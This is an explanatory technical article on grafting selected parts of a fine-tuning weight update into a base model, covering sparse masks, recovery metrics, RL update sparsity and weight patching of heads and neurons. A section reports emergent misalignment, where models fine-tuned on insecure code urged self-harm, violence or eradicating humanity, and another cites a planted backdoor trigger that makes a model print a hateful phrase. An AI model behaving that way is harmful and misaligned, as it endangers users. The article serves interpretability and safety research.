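# Grafting parts of a fine-tuning update into a base model

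## What it means to graft part of a weight update

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing neural network on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use it to teach a general language model a task, a tone or a body of facts. The training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An ordinary fine-tune can change hundreds of millions of them.

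Grafting is an experimental way to find out which of the weight changes made by fine-tuning produce a new behaviour. The behaviour may be a skill, such as classifying film reviews, or a disposition, such as a readiness to give harmful advice. A researcher copies a chosen part of the change into the original model, does no further training, and checks whether the model shows the new behaviour. Comparing the old and new weights is not enough, because a weight can change a lot without mattering much to the behaviour.

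The base model is the original model, before the fine-tuning under study. It may already be a chat assistant.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. That running vector is the residual stream. The model itself is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of transformers, describes both blocks as reading from the residual stream and then writing to it by adding their output. In the notation of Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, slightly simplified, one layer does this:

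z′ = z + Attn(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

Here z is the residual stream coming in, z″ is the stream going out, and Norm is a rescaling step.

Attention carries information from one token position to another. Each attention block contains several parallel heads. A head's query and key weights determine which positions it reads from, and its value and output weights determine what information it takes from them and how it adds that information to the residual stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a number from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream.

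Every head and neuron adds its own term to a shared stream, so a researcher can swap the weights of one and still run the model with its other weights unchanged. But components also read from that stream. A head moved from the fine-tuned model into the base model receives what the base model's earlier layers wrote, which may differ from what it received during fine-tuning.

### The graft and the reverse graft

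Write θ_base for the list of all the base model's weights and θ_ft for the same list after fine-tuning. The weight delta is the difference, θ_ft − θ_base. A graft adds a chosen part of it to the base model:

θ_graft = θ_base + m ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_base)

The mask m has a zero or a one for each weight, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The grafted model takes the fine-tuned value where the mask is one and keeps the base value where it is zero. The formula comes from *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023).

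Suppose a model has three weights, with base values of 0.50, −1.20 and 0.30 and fine-tuned values of 0.58, −1.20 and 0.10. The delta is 0.08, 0 and −0.20. A mask of 0, 0, 1 selects only the third weight, so the grafted model has the weights 0.50, −1.20 and 0.10. The unselected weights return to their base values rather than being set to zero, so the grafted model still benefits from the training done before fine-tuning.

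A reverse graft runs the other way. It starts from the fine-tuned model and sets the chosen weights back:

θ_reverse = θ_ft − m ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_base)

In the toy model this gives 0.58, −1.20 and 0.30. Algebra shows that this is the same model as a graft with the opposite mask, where the zeros and ones are swapped. So removing a piece from the fine-tuned model is the same experiment as grafting everything except that piece.

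The graft tests whether the chosen changes are sufficient for a behaviour. If the behaviour appears in the grafted model, those changes are enough to produce it when all other weights keep their base values. The reverse graft returns the chosen weights in the fine-tuned model to their base values to test whether the changes are necessary. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on those changes, given the rest of the update.

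Grafting a group of weights into the base model and reverting it in the fine-tuned model can lead to different conclusions about whether the group matters. If two groups have each learned enough to do the task, grafting either one works, but reverting either one does no harm because the other is still enough. If the task needs both groups, reverting either one destroys the behaviour, but grafting only one has no effect.

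Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, found an example of the redundant case. They fine-tuned the last six visual layers of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to recognise 13 patterns in synthetic financial charts. Accuracy rose from 13.6% to 98.5%. When they kept only the changes to the attention heads' value and output weights, the model scored 82.2%, which is most of the gain. Yet reverting those weights in the fine-tuned model did not change accuracy. Similarly, keeping only the MLP changes preserved almost the whole gain, while reverting them lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

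Someone who ran only the reversal would have concluded that the attention update did nothing. The researchers had expected the value and output weights to recover at most a quarter of the gain, but these weights recovered more in all five settings. The two edits are not exact opposites, because the reversal left one set of bias terms tuned. The redundancy did not hold on a harder task, telling aircraft models apart, where reverting the value and output weights lowered the score by 6.1 points and reverting the MLP lowered it by 12.7.

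There is no agreed threshold for how much of a behaviour must return for a set of changes to count as sufficient, or vanish for it to count as necessary. Liao and colleagues treat an accuracy loss of up to five points as low. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, set a much stricter test for a planted backdoor, a trigger tag that makes the model print a hateful phrase. Switching off the chosen part of the update has to bring the backdoor rate to exactly zero on a separate set of test prompts, and keeping only that part has to preserve the rate to within two standard errors of the full fine-tune. Such a test is possible because a backdoor is all-or-nothing. For most skills and dispositions, sufficiency and necessity are matters of degree and need to be reported as numbers.

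### Recovery

The number is recovery, the share of the gap between the base and the fine-tuned model that a graft closes:

recovery = (graft − base) / (fine-tuned − base)

If the base model scores 40% on a test, the fine-tuned model 90% and the graft 80%, recovery is (80 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.8. Recovery is 0 if the graft scores the same as the base model and 1 if it matches the fine-tuned model. It falls below 0 if the graft does worse than the base model, and rises above 1 if it does better than the fine-tuned model.

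This is easily confused with a simpler ratio, the graft's score divided by the fine-tuned score. In the example, that ratio is 80/90, or 89%, which is higher than 0.8. But the base model would already get 40/90, or 44%, even though it contains none of the update. The well-known result of Panigrahi and colleagues, that a tiny set of weights is responsible for over 95% of performance, uses the simpler ratio.

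How much a graft recovers also depends on the measure. In the chart experiment, reverting the value and output weights left accuracy unchanged but shrank the margin between the right answer and its nearest rival, an effect that accuracy was too coarse to detect. Sun and colleagues rank components by an internal measure. They measure how closely the residual stream at one chosen layer matches a direction associated with following instructions, then compute how much of the gap in that match a transplanted head or neuron restores. A high score means that an internal state has returned, but because the method doesn't score the output, only a further test can show whether the behaviour has returned too.

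Finally, recovery is a useful measure only when the base and fine-tuned scores clearly differ. If fine-tuning moved the score by only a point or two, the denominator is so small that measurement noise can push recovery to almost any value.

### What researchers graft

The smallest unit one can graft is a single parameter, and the mask can select any set of weights in the model. One can also graft whole components, such as an attention head, a neuron or a layer. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) replaced all the parameters in a run of layers of an instruction-tuned model with those of a reasoning-trained one. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, produces a low-rank update, which is a sum of rank-one terms. Each term affects the whole weight matrix, so one can graft a term by adding it, without a mask over individual weights. One can also add the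 whole delta, scaled up or down.

Papers use different names for these operations. Liao and colleagues call the graft "retention" and the reverse graft "reversion", and weight patching is a graft of one or more components. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses "grafting" differently, to mean training an update on a model's raw pre-trained checkpoint and then adding all of it to the later, post-trained checkpoint. That paper studies whether an update made for one model works in another, rather than which part of the update produces its effect.

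Activation patching is a related method in which a researcher replaces an internal activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run or another model. This changes the model's activations on a given input but not its weights.

### Emergent misalignment and how researchers score it

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. On questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for eradicating humanity. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses were misaligned, compared with 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct,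 an open model.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter definition. The fine-tuning must cause the increase in misbehaviour. The prompt and the harmful content of the answer must both fall outside the training domain, so more bad medical advice from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice does not count. The model's behaviour must also change, not just its capability, since a less capable model will also give some bad answers.

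Researchers usually test for misalignment by asking the fine-tuned model a short list of open-ended questions, very often the eight that Betley and colleagues used, and sampling many answers to each. A second language model, the judge, rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned when its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50. The judge's instructions in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reserve a coherence score of 0 for text that makes no sense and allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 if it is clear.

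The coherence floor matters even more for grafts than for ordinary fine-tunes, because a graft combines weights that were never trained together and can break the model. A broken model may get a low alignment score for producing garbled text, so without the floor it could be mistaken for a malicious one.

Misalignment rates from different papers are not comparable, even though the scoring rules look standard. Small differences in those rules can matter, such as requiring coherence above 50, as *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does, instead of at least 50. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical answers, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on which judge they used and whether answers exactly on a threshold counted. The threshold rule presumably matters because judges often give round-number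 scores. Comparisons within one study hold up better. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) moved the alignment cut-off in steps from 20 to 40, and at every step more than 96% of the training runs showed a change in the same direction.

Papers also use different denominators for the misalignment rate. Betley and colleagues report misaligned answers as a share of coherent answers, while Drake and Eberstadt report them as a share of all answers. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen-Coder experiment, they reported that 6.6% of coherent answers, or 4.8% of all 400 answers, were misaligned. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) also keeps filtered answers in the denominator and counts them as zero.

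Recovery also depends on whether incoherent answers are counted. Suppose the base model never gives a misaligned answer. Out of 100 answers, the fine-tuned model gives 90 coherent ones, of which 18 are misaligned, and the graft gives 45 coherent ones, of which 9 are misaligned. Among coherent answers, both misalignment rates are 20%, so recovery is 1. Among all answers, the rates are 18% and 9%, so recovery is 0.5. Both figures are correct, but each on its own would give a reader a different idea of what the grafted weights do.

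A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour a model has. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets each and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. The rate on the usual eight questions tracked the average shift quite well, with a correlation of 0.84. But they found 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, and in 68% of those pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no change from the base model and 1 means the worst possible result. A graft could therefore match the fine-tuned model's misalignment rate and still have a different mixture of faults.

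## Learning a sparse mask that carries a skill

Even a small language model has far too many possible masks to try one by one. In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues instead trained the mask with gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a model's weights. Their masks selected at most one weight in ten thousand, and the grafted models still came close to the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned ones. However, the result comes from small models and an optimiser that developers now rarely use for language models.

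### Training the mask

The main experiments used RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model that predicts missing words in a text. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on 13 classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote each task as a gap for the model to fill, so the right word after a film review might be "great" or "terrible". They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight. They froze the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors, which left about 85 million weights to train.

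The researchers began the search by ranking all weights by the size of their change, |θ_ft − θ_base|. They set the starting mask m₀ to one for the top 0.001%, about 850 weights.

Gradient descent works by small adjustments, but a mask entry can only be zero or one. So they gave each weight an adjustable number S and passed it through the sigmoid function, σ(S) = 1/(1 + e^−S), which always lies between 0 and 1. During training the mask is

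m = m₀ ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − m₀) ⊙ σ(S)

At first every σ(S) is close to 0, so m is almost the same as m₀. If a weight's σ(S) rises towards 1, its mask entry flips, so a weight outside the starting mask is added and a weight inside it is removed.

They then took about 100 gradient steps on the task loss, the grafted model's error on the task. Only S changes in these steps, while the base and fine-tuned weights stay fixed. The chain rule gives the signal that drives the search:

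∂L/∂mᵢ = (θ_ft,i − θ_base,i) × ∂L/∂θᵢ

Here L is the loss and i indexes a single weight. Switching on a weight's change helps if the change is in a direction that lowers the loss, and it helps more when the product is large. A weight that moved far still has a small product if the loss hardly depends on it. The products are tiny, which is probably why the learning rate for S was ten million. Stopping after so few steps keeps most mask entries from flipping, and the final masks contained at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500.

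### What the grafts recovered

With 4,096 training examples per class, the fine-tuned models averaged 92.0% accuracy on the single-sentence tasks and the grafts averaged 91.3%. On the harder two-sentence tasks, the fine-tuned models averaged 84.3% and the grafts 80.9%. With 64 examples per class, the fine-tuned models averaged 89.1% and the grafts 87.7% on the single-sentence tasks, and the averages on the two-sentence tasks were 73.3% and 70.6%.

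The grafts were also better calibrated than the fine-tuned models. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, computed over groups of predictions with similar confidence. A model that is 95% sure of answers that are right 85% of the time has an error of ten points. In the larger-data setting, grafting reduced the average error from 7.5 to 2.5 points on single-sentence tasks and from 13.2 to 3.6 on two-sentence tasks. The fine-tuned models were very confident even when they were wrong, and the grafts were much less so.

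Masks had to be somewhat larger when there was more training data. With 50,000 examples per class, Panigrahi and colleagues used masks covering 0.03% of the parameters. They got 88.9% on QNLI, which tests whether a passage answers a question, compared with 91.8% for the full fine-tune. GPT-2 small, which generates text from left to right as today's chat models do, needed masks of 0.05%.

These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing what other masks of the same size achieve. The table gives results for four of the tasks: film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News), QNLI, and duplicate questions (QQP). All figures are percentages, and those for QQP are F1 scores, which balance missed matches against false ones.

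| Model | SST-2 | AG News | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | 92.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| Graft, trained mask (0.01%) | 92.4 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 76.3 |
| Graft, Fisher mask (0.01%) | 90.8 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 57.0 |
| Graft, random mask (0.01%) | 77.8 | 65.8 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Trained mask's region, retrained from base | 92.2 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 78.1 |
| Biases trained alone (0.1%) | 92.4 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 79.4 |

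A random graft changes so few weights that its score is a reasonable estimate of the base model's. On that assumption, the trained mask's recovery is about 1.0 on SST-2, 0.94 on AG News, 0.91 on QNLI and 0.88 on QQP. This measure is slightly less favorable than "over 95% of performance", but the recovery is still remarkable for 8,500 weights. Random masks a hundred times larger did hardly better than the small ones, scoring 50.7% on QNLI, which is about chance.

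The Fisher mask selects the weights to which the base model's predictions are most sensitive. It does well on film reviews but badly on the other three tasks, and it shares around a tenth of its weights with the trained mask. Untrained masks made of the weights that changed most during fine-tuning also do much worse than trained masks at these small sizes. The result therefore depends on the 100 gradient steps used to train the mask.

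Panigrahi and colleagues also tested setting the unselected weights to zero, as in pruning, instead of returning them to their base values. No skill remained without retraining, even when the mask kept 90% of the weights. The trained mask therefore marks a small correction to the base model, not a small network that could do the task by itself.

The researchers also went back to the base model and fine-tuned only the weights in the mask. This did about as well as the graft on two tasks and better on QNLI and QQP. But the QNLI graft did better on unfamiliar data from SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 80.1%, compared with 66.4% for the retrained region and 62.1% for the full fine-tune. The same weights can evidently hold two rather different solutions, so describing a skill requires their values as well as their positions in the network.

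### Why biases work when trained alone

The last row of the table describes BitFit, which fine-tunes only a model's biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output. Biases make up about 0.1% of the weights, yet BitFit nearly matches full fine-tuning on all four tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues found that grafting the biases from an ordinary fine-tune does not carry over the skill, even though training only the biases can be enough to learn a task.

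The two experiments use the same positions in the network, but training changed the parameters there by different amounts. In a toy model where every input is 1, the output is the sum of 99 weights and one bias, and the task is to raise that output by 1. If SGD can change all 100 parameters, they have the same gradient, so each rises by 0.01. Grafting the bias alone then raises the output by only 0.01, a hundredth of what the task requires. If SGD can change only the bias, it raises the bias by 1, which solves the task.

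A second reason, in a real network, is that ordinary fine-tuning trains the biases together with the weight matrices, and the graft leaves out the changes to those matrices. BitFit trains the biases while the matrices stay at their base values, which are the values the finished model uses.

Successfully training one part of a model, whether its biases or any other component, shows that the part can hold the skill. Only a graft or reverse graft from an ordinary fine-tune can test whether ordinary fine-tuning puts the skill there. The weights in the trained masks were mostly not biases but the value weights of attention, the first layer of the MLPs, and the layer-normalisation weights that rescale the residual stream. For most tasks they were concentrated in the middle layers of the model.

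### Several skills in one model

Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned a single RoBERTa model on eight datasets at once, then trained one mask per task on the combined update. Each mask started empty, because starting from the parameters that changed most during fine-tuning would have given every task the same initial mask. The trained masks had almost no overlap.

Low overlap alone is weak evidence for separate skills, since two random masks of this size would hardly overlap either. But pairs of similar tasks, such as two kinds of review or two versions of the sentence-inference task, shared more weights than other pairs did. Grafting one task's region helped that task and a few related ones but did little for the rest. The benefit could go only one way, as when the region for MRPC, a paraphrase task, improved QQP but the QQP region did nothing for MRPC.

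They then combined the regions of several tasks in one graft. Although these regions had not been trained to work together, the combined graft recovered around 70% of the accuracy gain on the tasks in the group, again with little benefit for unrelated tasks. Ten further gradient steps on the joint mask raised the recovered share to about 80%.

### The AdamW problem

All of these results depended on fine-tuning with SGD. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on SST-2 and QNLI with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, they found no sparse graft that performed well, even though the fine-tuned models were about as accurate as those trained with SGD.

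The researchers left for later work the question of why a sparse graft works better after SGD than after AdamW, but the update rules suggest a reason. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so most weights move by similar amounts even when their gradients differ greatly. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 100 and 10,000 others have a gradient of 1 each. For a small step, a weight's contribution to lowering the loss is its movement times its gradient. Under SGD, the single weight contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000 units and the others together contribute 10,000 × 1 × 1 = 10,000, so grafting one weight brings half the benefit. If every weight instead moves by 1 unit, as it roughly would under AdamW, the single weight contributes only 100 units against the same 10,000, or about 1% of the total, and the rest of the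 benefit is spread over weights that SGD would barely have moved by comparison.

*Do We Need Adam?* (2026) fits this picture, since it reports strong and sparse reinforcement learning in large language models with plain SGD.

Panigrahi and colleagues recovered sparse grafts by adding an L1 penalty to the AdamW fine-tuning. The penalty adds 0.001 times the total absolute movement of all weights to the loss, so a weight moves only if this lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. The method is useful for training a model with a detachable skill, but it is almost no help in finding where a skill is stored in an existing model, because the penalty changes the model under study and can't be added once fine-tuning is done.

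In the eight-task setting, however, the AdamW model gave task-specific sparse grafts without any penalty. The researchers guessed that having to do well on many tasks at once pushes a model to keep them separate. That would be good news for large chat models, which learn thousands of tasks in one fine-tune, but the evidence comes from a single small model.

### Larger models

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, took up the method as a way to merge several fine-tuned models into one. They simplified the search. The mask is just σ(S), and a penalty controls its size:

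minimise L(θ_base + σ(S) ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_base)) + λ × (sum of all σ(S))

The number λ sets the penalty for each selected weight. After training, they rounded every mask entry to zero or one. The masks selected 1% of the weights, a hundred times more than the previous year's RoBERTa masks. They averaged 80.4% over twelve RoBERTa tasks, against 81.1% for the full fine-tunes, and 89.5% over eight image tasks with CLIP, against 90.5%. The older procedure scored 80.1% on the RoBERTa tasks and 87.1% on the image tasks, so the new one is clearly better only on images. The RoBERTa models were fine-tuned with SGD, so these results don't resolve the AdamW problem.

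Their test on a larger text generator was GPT2-XL, with about 1.5 billion weights. They took three fine-tuned versions from a public repository and trained a 1% mask for each:

| Test | Fine-tuned | Graft |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 27.3 | 26.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| ARC (school science) | 47.2 | 47.5 |

He and colleagues report these as recovering 97%, 89% and 101% of performance. The first figure is nearly meaningless because the fine-tuned model scored close to the 25% that guessing gets on MMLU's four-option questions, so it had almost no skill to transplant. They had looked through dozens of fine-tuned versions of GPT2-XL and found that most weren't noticeably better than the original at their own task, which suggests that this test was hard to run on public models of that era. The ARC result is the best of the three, but it covers only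 one task.

*Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) is the direct successor on current models. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The paper uses the same graft equation and looks for the sparsest mask on the weight delta that still preserves the fine-tuned behaviour, because a small carrier is easier to identify and to target when the model is running. Across a range of settings, sparser carriers also allowed a more complete return to the base model, even though a smaller mask leaves more of the delta outside it. This is encouraging for those who want to remove a behaviour, but a carrier optimised to be small and removable may not be where ordinary fine-tuning would have left the behaviour.

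### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

There would be less need to search for a mask if fine-tuning changed only a few weights. In 2025, reinforcement learning appeared to do this. It trains a model on answers that receive a reward or a preference rating, and the answers often come from the model itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after this stage and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, the unchanged share was 6% to 15%.

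Almost every weight matrix had a similar share of the changed weights. The updates had nearly full rank, so a low-rank approximation would miss much of them.

Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. They tried this with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and PRIME, which rewards steps in mathematical reasoning. Test scores were slightly higher than with full training (41.9 against 40.3 for DPO, 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME), and every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its value in the fully trained model. About 60% of the weights that changed under one random seed also changed under another, compared with 37% expected by chance.

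These results don't test grafting, because a mask that contains every changed weight reproduces the fine-tuned model by definition. The retraining shows that the model can reach the solution without changing the frozen weights along the way. It is still unknown whether a small part of the changed weights would carry the skill. In a model with 8 billion weights, even 20% is 1.6 billion, far more than a few thousand.

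Much of the sparsity also comes from rounding. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with low precision. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but rounding erases any update smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is any change below about 0.00008. Reinforcement learning uses very small learning rates because larger ones make it unstable, so most updates fall below this threshold. In one run on a 30-billion-weight model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of the weights stayed the same after an update in the trainer's 32-bit copy, while 97.6% stayed the same in FP16, a 16-bit format somewhat more precise than bfloat16. The share was higher still in bfloat16 and highest in an 8-bit format.

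These counts are for single updates, while Mukherjee and colleagues looked at whole training runs, in which small changes can add up in the 32-bit copy until they are large enough to show in the bfloat16 weights. A more careful count still finds a difference between training methods. Using a test suited to bfloat16, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

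Rounding may also explain why two findings seem to conflict. The masks trained by He and colleagues picked mostly layer-normalisation weights, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hardly changed these weights. Layer-normalisation weights usually start at 1, fifty times larger than a weight of 0.02, so a change has to be fifty times larger to survive rounding. They could therefore be important to a skill and still appear unchanged in the stored model.

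The sparsity of an update also depends on the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the main cause of sparse updates is training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. If so, fine-tuning on harmful answers that the base model would almost never give should produce a dense update, and anyone grafting part of it would have to search the whole delta.

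### Can training a mask build the skill?

Training a mask on a task is still training on the task, because gradient descent can learn which changes to keep even though it can't give the weights new values. The 100 steps may assemble a skill from the available changes rather than find one that fine-tuning put in those 8,500 weights.

In principle, a learned mask could lower the loss even if the delta it selects from contained no skill. Suppose the fine-tuning delta is replaced with random noise, where δᵢ is the noise on weight i and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. For small changes, a mask with entries mᵢ changes the loss by approximately the sum of mᵢ × δᵢ × gᵢ. About half of the random changes will lower the loss, so a mask that switches on only the most helpful ones will lower it too. With enough weights to pick from, the effect could be large.

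There are about 2^125,000 ways to select 8,500 weights out of 85 million, so a mask can in principle store about 125,000 bits. The QNLI training set had 8,192 yes-or-no labels, which take at most 8,192 bits to store. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) adapts a model that handles images and text by learning a mask over its pre-trained weights, with no weight delta to select from. Adapting a model by selection alone is a recognised technique, so a sparse graft needs evidence that its effect does not come from selection alone.

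The starting mask is only partly reassuring. It had about 850 weights and the final mask had up to 8,500, so training may have added nine-tenths of the final region. The starting mask also performed much worse on its own.

Some of the evidence from Panigrahi and colleagues suggests that the mask finds a skill already present in the fine-tuning update. Their grafts couldn't fit the training data perfectly, and training accuracy was only about one point above test accuracy, so the masks were not memorising labels. The grafts also gave the same answers as the fine-tuned models on 95.2% of single-sentence test items and 88.9% of two-sentence ones. On QNLI, where the two models had accuracies of 88.0% and 84.7%, they agreed on 88.9% of items, compared with the roughly 76% expected if their errors were unrelated. But any two competent models tend to get the same hard questions wrong. A better test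 would compare the graft with a second model fine-tuned from another random seed. If the graft agrees much more with the model it was taken from than with the second one, it has kept something specific to the original model.

Another approach is to choose the mask without using the task's own data. He et al. trained their GPT2-XL masks on substitute datasets to avoid leaking test questions, so mask training is less likely to explain the good results, though a related dataset can still teach a related skill. They also tried masks based only on the size of each weight's change, with no task data. These worked best in merged models when they covered 5% to 10% of the weights, compared with about 1% for trained masks. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) selects the rows of the weight matrices where the two models' internal activations differ most, then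 transfers the delta only in those rows. Neither the size-based nor the activation-based masks use the task loss, so they could not have been fitted to it. The evidence for localisation is therefore stronger at a few per cent of the weights than at 0.01%.

Researchers can also test a trained mask more strictly. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) trains masks over neurons and attention heads to find the ones a model uses to answer a given question about a given fact. The selected components have to be necessary and sufficient, and switching them off should affect neither other facts nor other kinds of question about the same fact. These criteria would also suit grafts, although the paper only switches components off. For some tasks, the training also rewards a change from the right answer to a wrong one, because otherwise a mask that merely breaks the model would look like a success.

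The most direct control would be to shuffle the delta by moving the fine-tuning changes to random positions within each weight matrix, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. One would then train a mask on the shuffled delta with the same data, number of steps and 0.01% limit. On QNLI, the real delta gave 84.7% with a trained mask and 50.7% with a random one. A score near 51% on the shuffled delta would mean that the trained mask depends on the arrangement fine-tuning produced, while a score in the eighties would mean that mask training can build the skill without it. The comparisons that Panigrahi and colleagues published can't distinguish these cases because they vary only the mask.

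## Grafting layers, attention heads and neurons

A component graft copies every change that fine-tuning made to one part of a model, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer, whereas a sparse mask can select single weights from anywhere in the model. Llama 3.2 3B, an open model with about 3 billion weights, has 672 heads and 229,376 MLP neurons, few enough for a researcher to graft each one separately and measure its effect without training a mask. Sun and colleagues call this method weight patching. They applied it to instruction tuning, which trains a raw text predictor to follow requests, and looked for the parts that enable the model to obey simple formatting rules.

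### The weights of a head and a neuron

To graft a head, Sun and colleagues copy its query and output weights and leave its key and value weights at their base values. Recent models often share key and value weights among several heads to save memory. In Llama 3.2 3B, the 24 heads in a layer share eight sets, so copying one set would change three heads at once, making it impossible to tell which head caused the effect.

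Because the score leaves out the value weights, a head that instruction tuning changed mainly through those weights would get a low score. This is plausible because the masks that Panigrahi and colleagues trained selected many value weights, and the attention graft that recovered most of CLIP's skill with chart patterns copied value and output weights together. A low score is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning did little to a head.

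A neuron in a Llama MLP has three parts. Write x for the rescaled residual stream at one token position. Neuron j computes the number

aⱼ = SiLU(gⱼ · x) × (uⱼ · x)

and adds aⱼ × dⱼ to the stream. Here gⱼ is a column of the layer's gate matrix, uⱼ is a column of its up matrix, and dⱼ is a row of its down matrix. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The gate and up columns determine when the neuron fires and how strongly, and the down row determines what it writes. The graft copies all three, which comes to 9,216 weights per neuron in the 3B model.

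### Scoring an internal state

The prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or avoiding commas. Sun and colleagues scored the residual stream instead of generating full answers for every graft. Generating answers would be slow and would reveal little, since a single neuron rarely determines whether an answer is in capitals.

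They first ran the instruction-tuned model on several hundred pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included the instruction. At each layer, they averaged the difference in the residual stream at a fixed token position to get a direction. They then added each layer's direction to the base model's residual stream and chose the layer where this did the most to make the model follow the instruction. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was usually layer 17 of 28.

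Let F(M, x) be the similarity between that direction and the stream of model M at that layer, on prompt x. The score of a component c is

score(c) = average over x of [F(graft, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)]

This is recovery, with an internal similarity in place of a test score.

The similarity is more sensitive than the text of the answer, because it changes a little with every relevant neuron, while the text may not change until hundreds of them are in place. But a graft can raise the similarity without making the model follow the instruction. There is some reason to trust the direction, since adding it to the base model brought accuracy close to the tuned model's on the tasks studied, and occasionally above it. On the capital-letters task in Llama 3.1 8B, ranking components by their effect on next-token probabilities instead selected nearly the same heads and neurons.

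Components after the chosen layer cannot change the residual stream at that layer, so Sun and colleagues scored them by how far a graft moved the model's next-token probabilities towards those of the tuned model.

The method also works only for behaviours that have a strong enough direction. Only six IFEval tasks did: writing in capitals, avoiding commas, adding a title, dividing the text into sections, highlighting sections, and wrapping the answer in quotation marks. The model may handle the other instructions quite differently. To use weight patching on a disposition, one would first have to find a direction for it.

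### A faster estimate

Grafting all the neurons one at a time took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for Llama 2 13B. Sun and colleagues therefore derived an estimate that needs no grafts. Let δₚ be the change that fine-tuning made to weight p. Grafting component c moves each weight in its slice by δₚ, and for small changes the effect on F is approximately linear:

F(graft, x) − F(base, x) ≈ sum over p in c of δₚ × ∂F(base, x)/∂θₚ

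A component's first-order score is the product of delta and gradient, summed over the component, divided by the gap between the tuned and base models, and averaged over prompts. Every gradient comes from the base model, so one backward pass per batch of prompts supplies the gradients for all components, and the rest is simple arithmetic. Panigrahi and colleagues used the same product of delta and gradient to guide their mask search, but without summing it over whole components.

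The estimate is inaccurate when changes are large or amplify each other. Suppose fine-tuning doubles both a neuron's activation and the vector it writes, each from 1 to 2. The neuron's contribution rises from 1 to 4, an increase of 3, but the linear formula adds the effects of the two changes separately and gives an increase of 2.

The table compares the estimate with exact grafts. Overlap is the share of the top 20 heads or top 1,000 neurons that the two methods have in common, averaged over the six tasks.

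| Model | Component | Overlap | Time, exact grafts | Time, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Heads | 66% | 385 s | 4 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Heads | 68% | 1,100 s | 5 s |
| Llama 2 13B | Heads | 66% | 3,097 s | 16 s |
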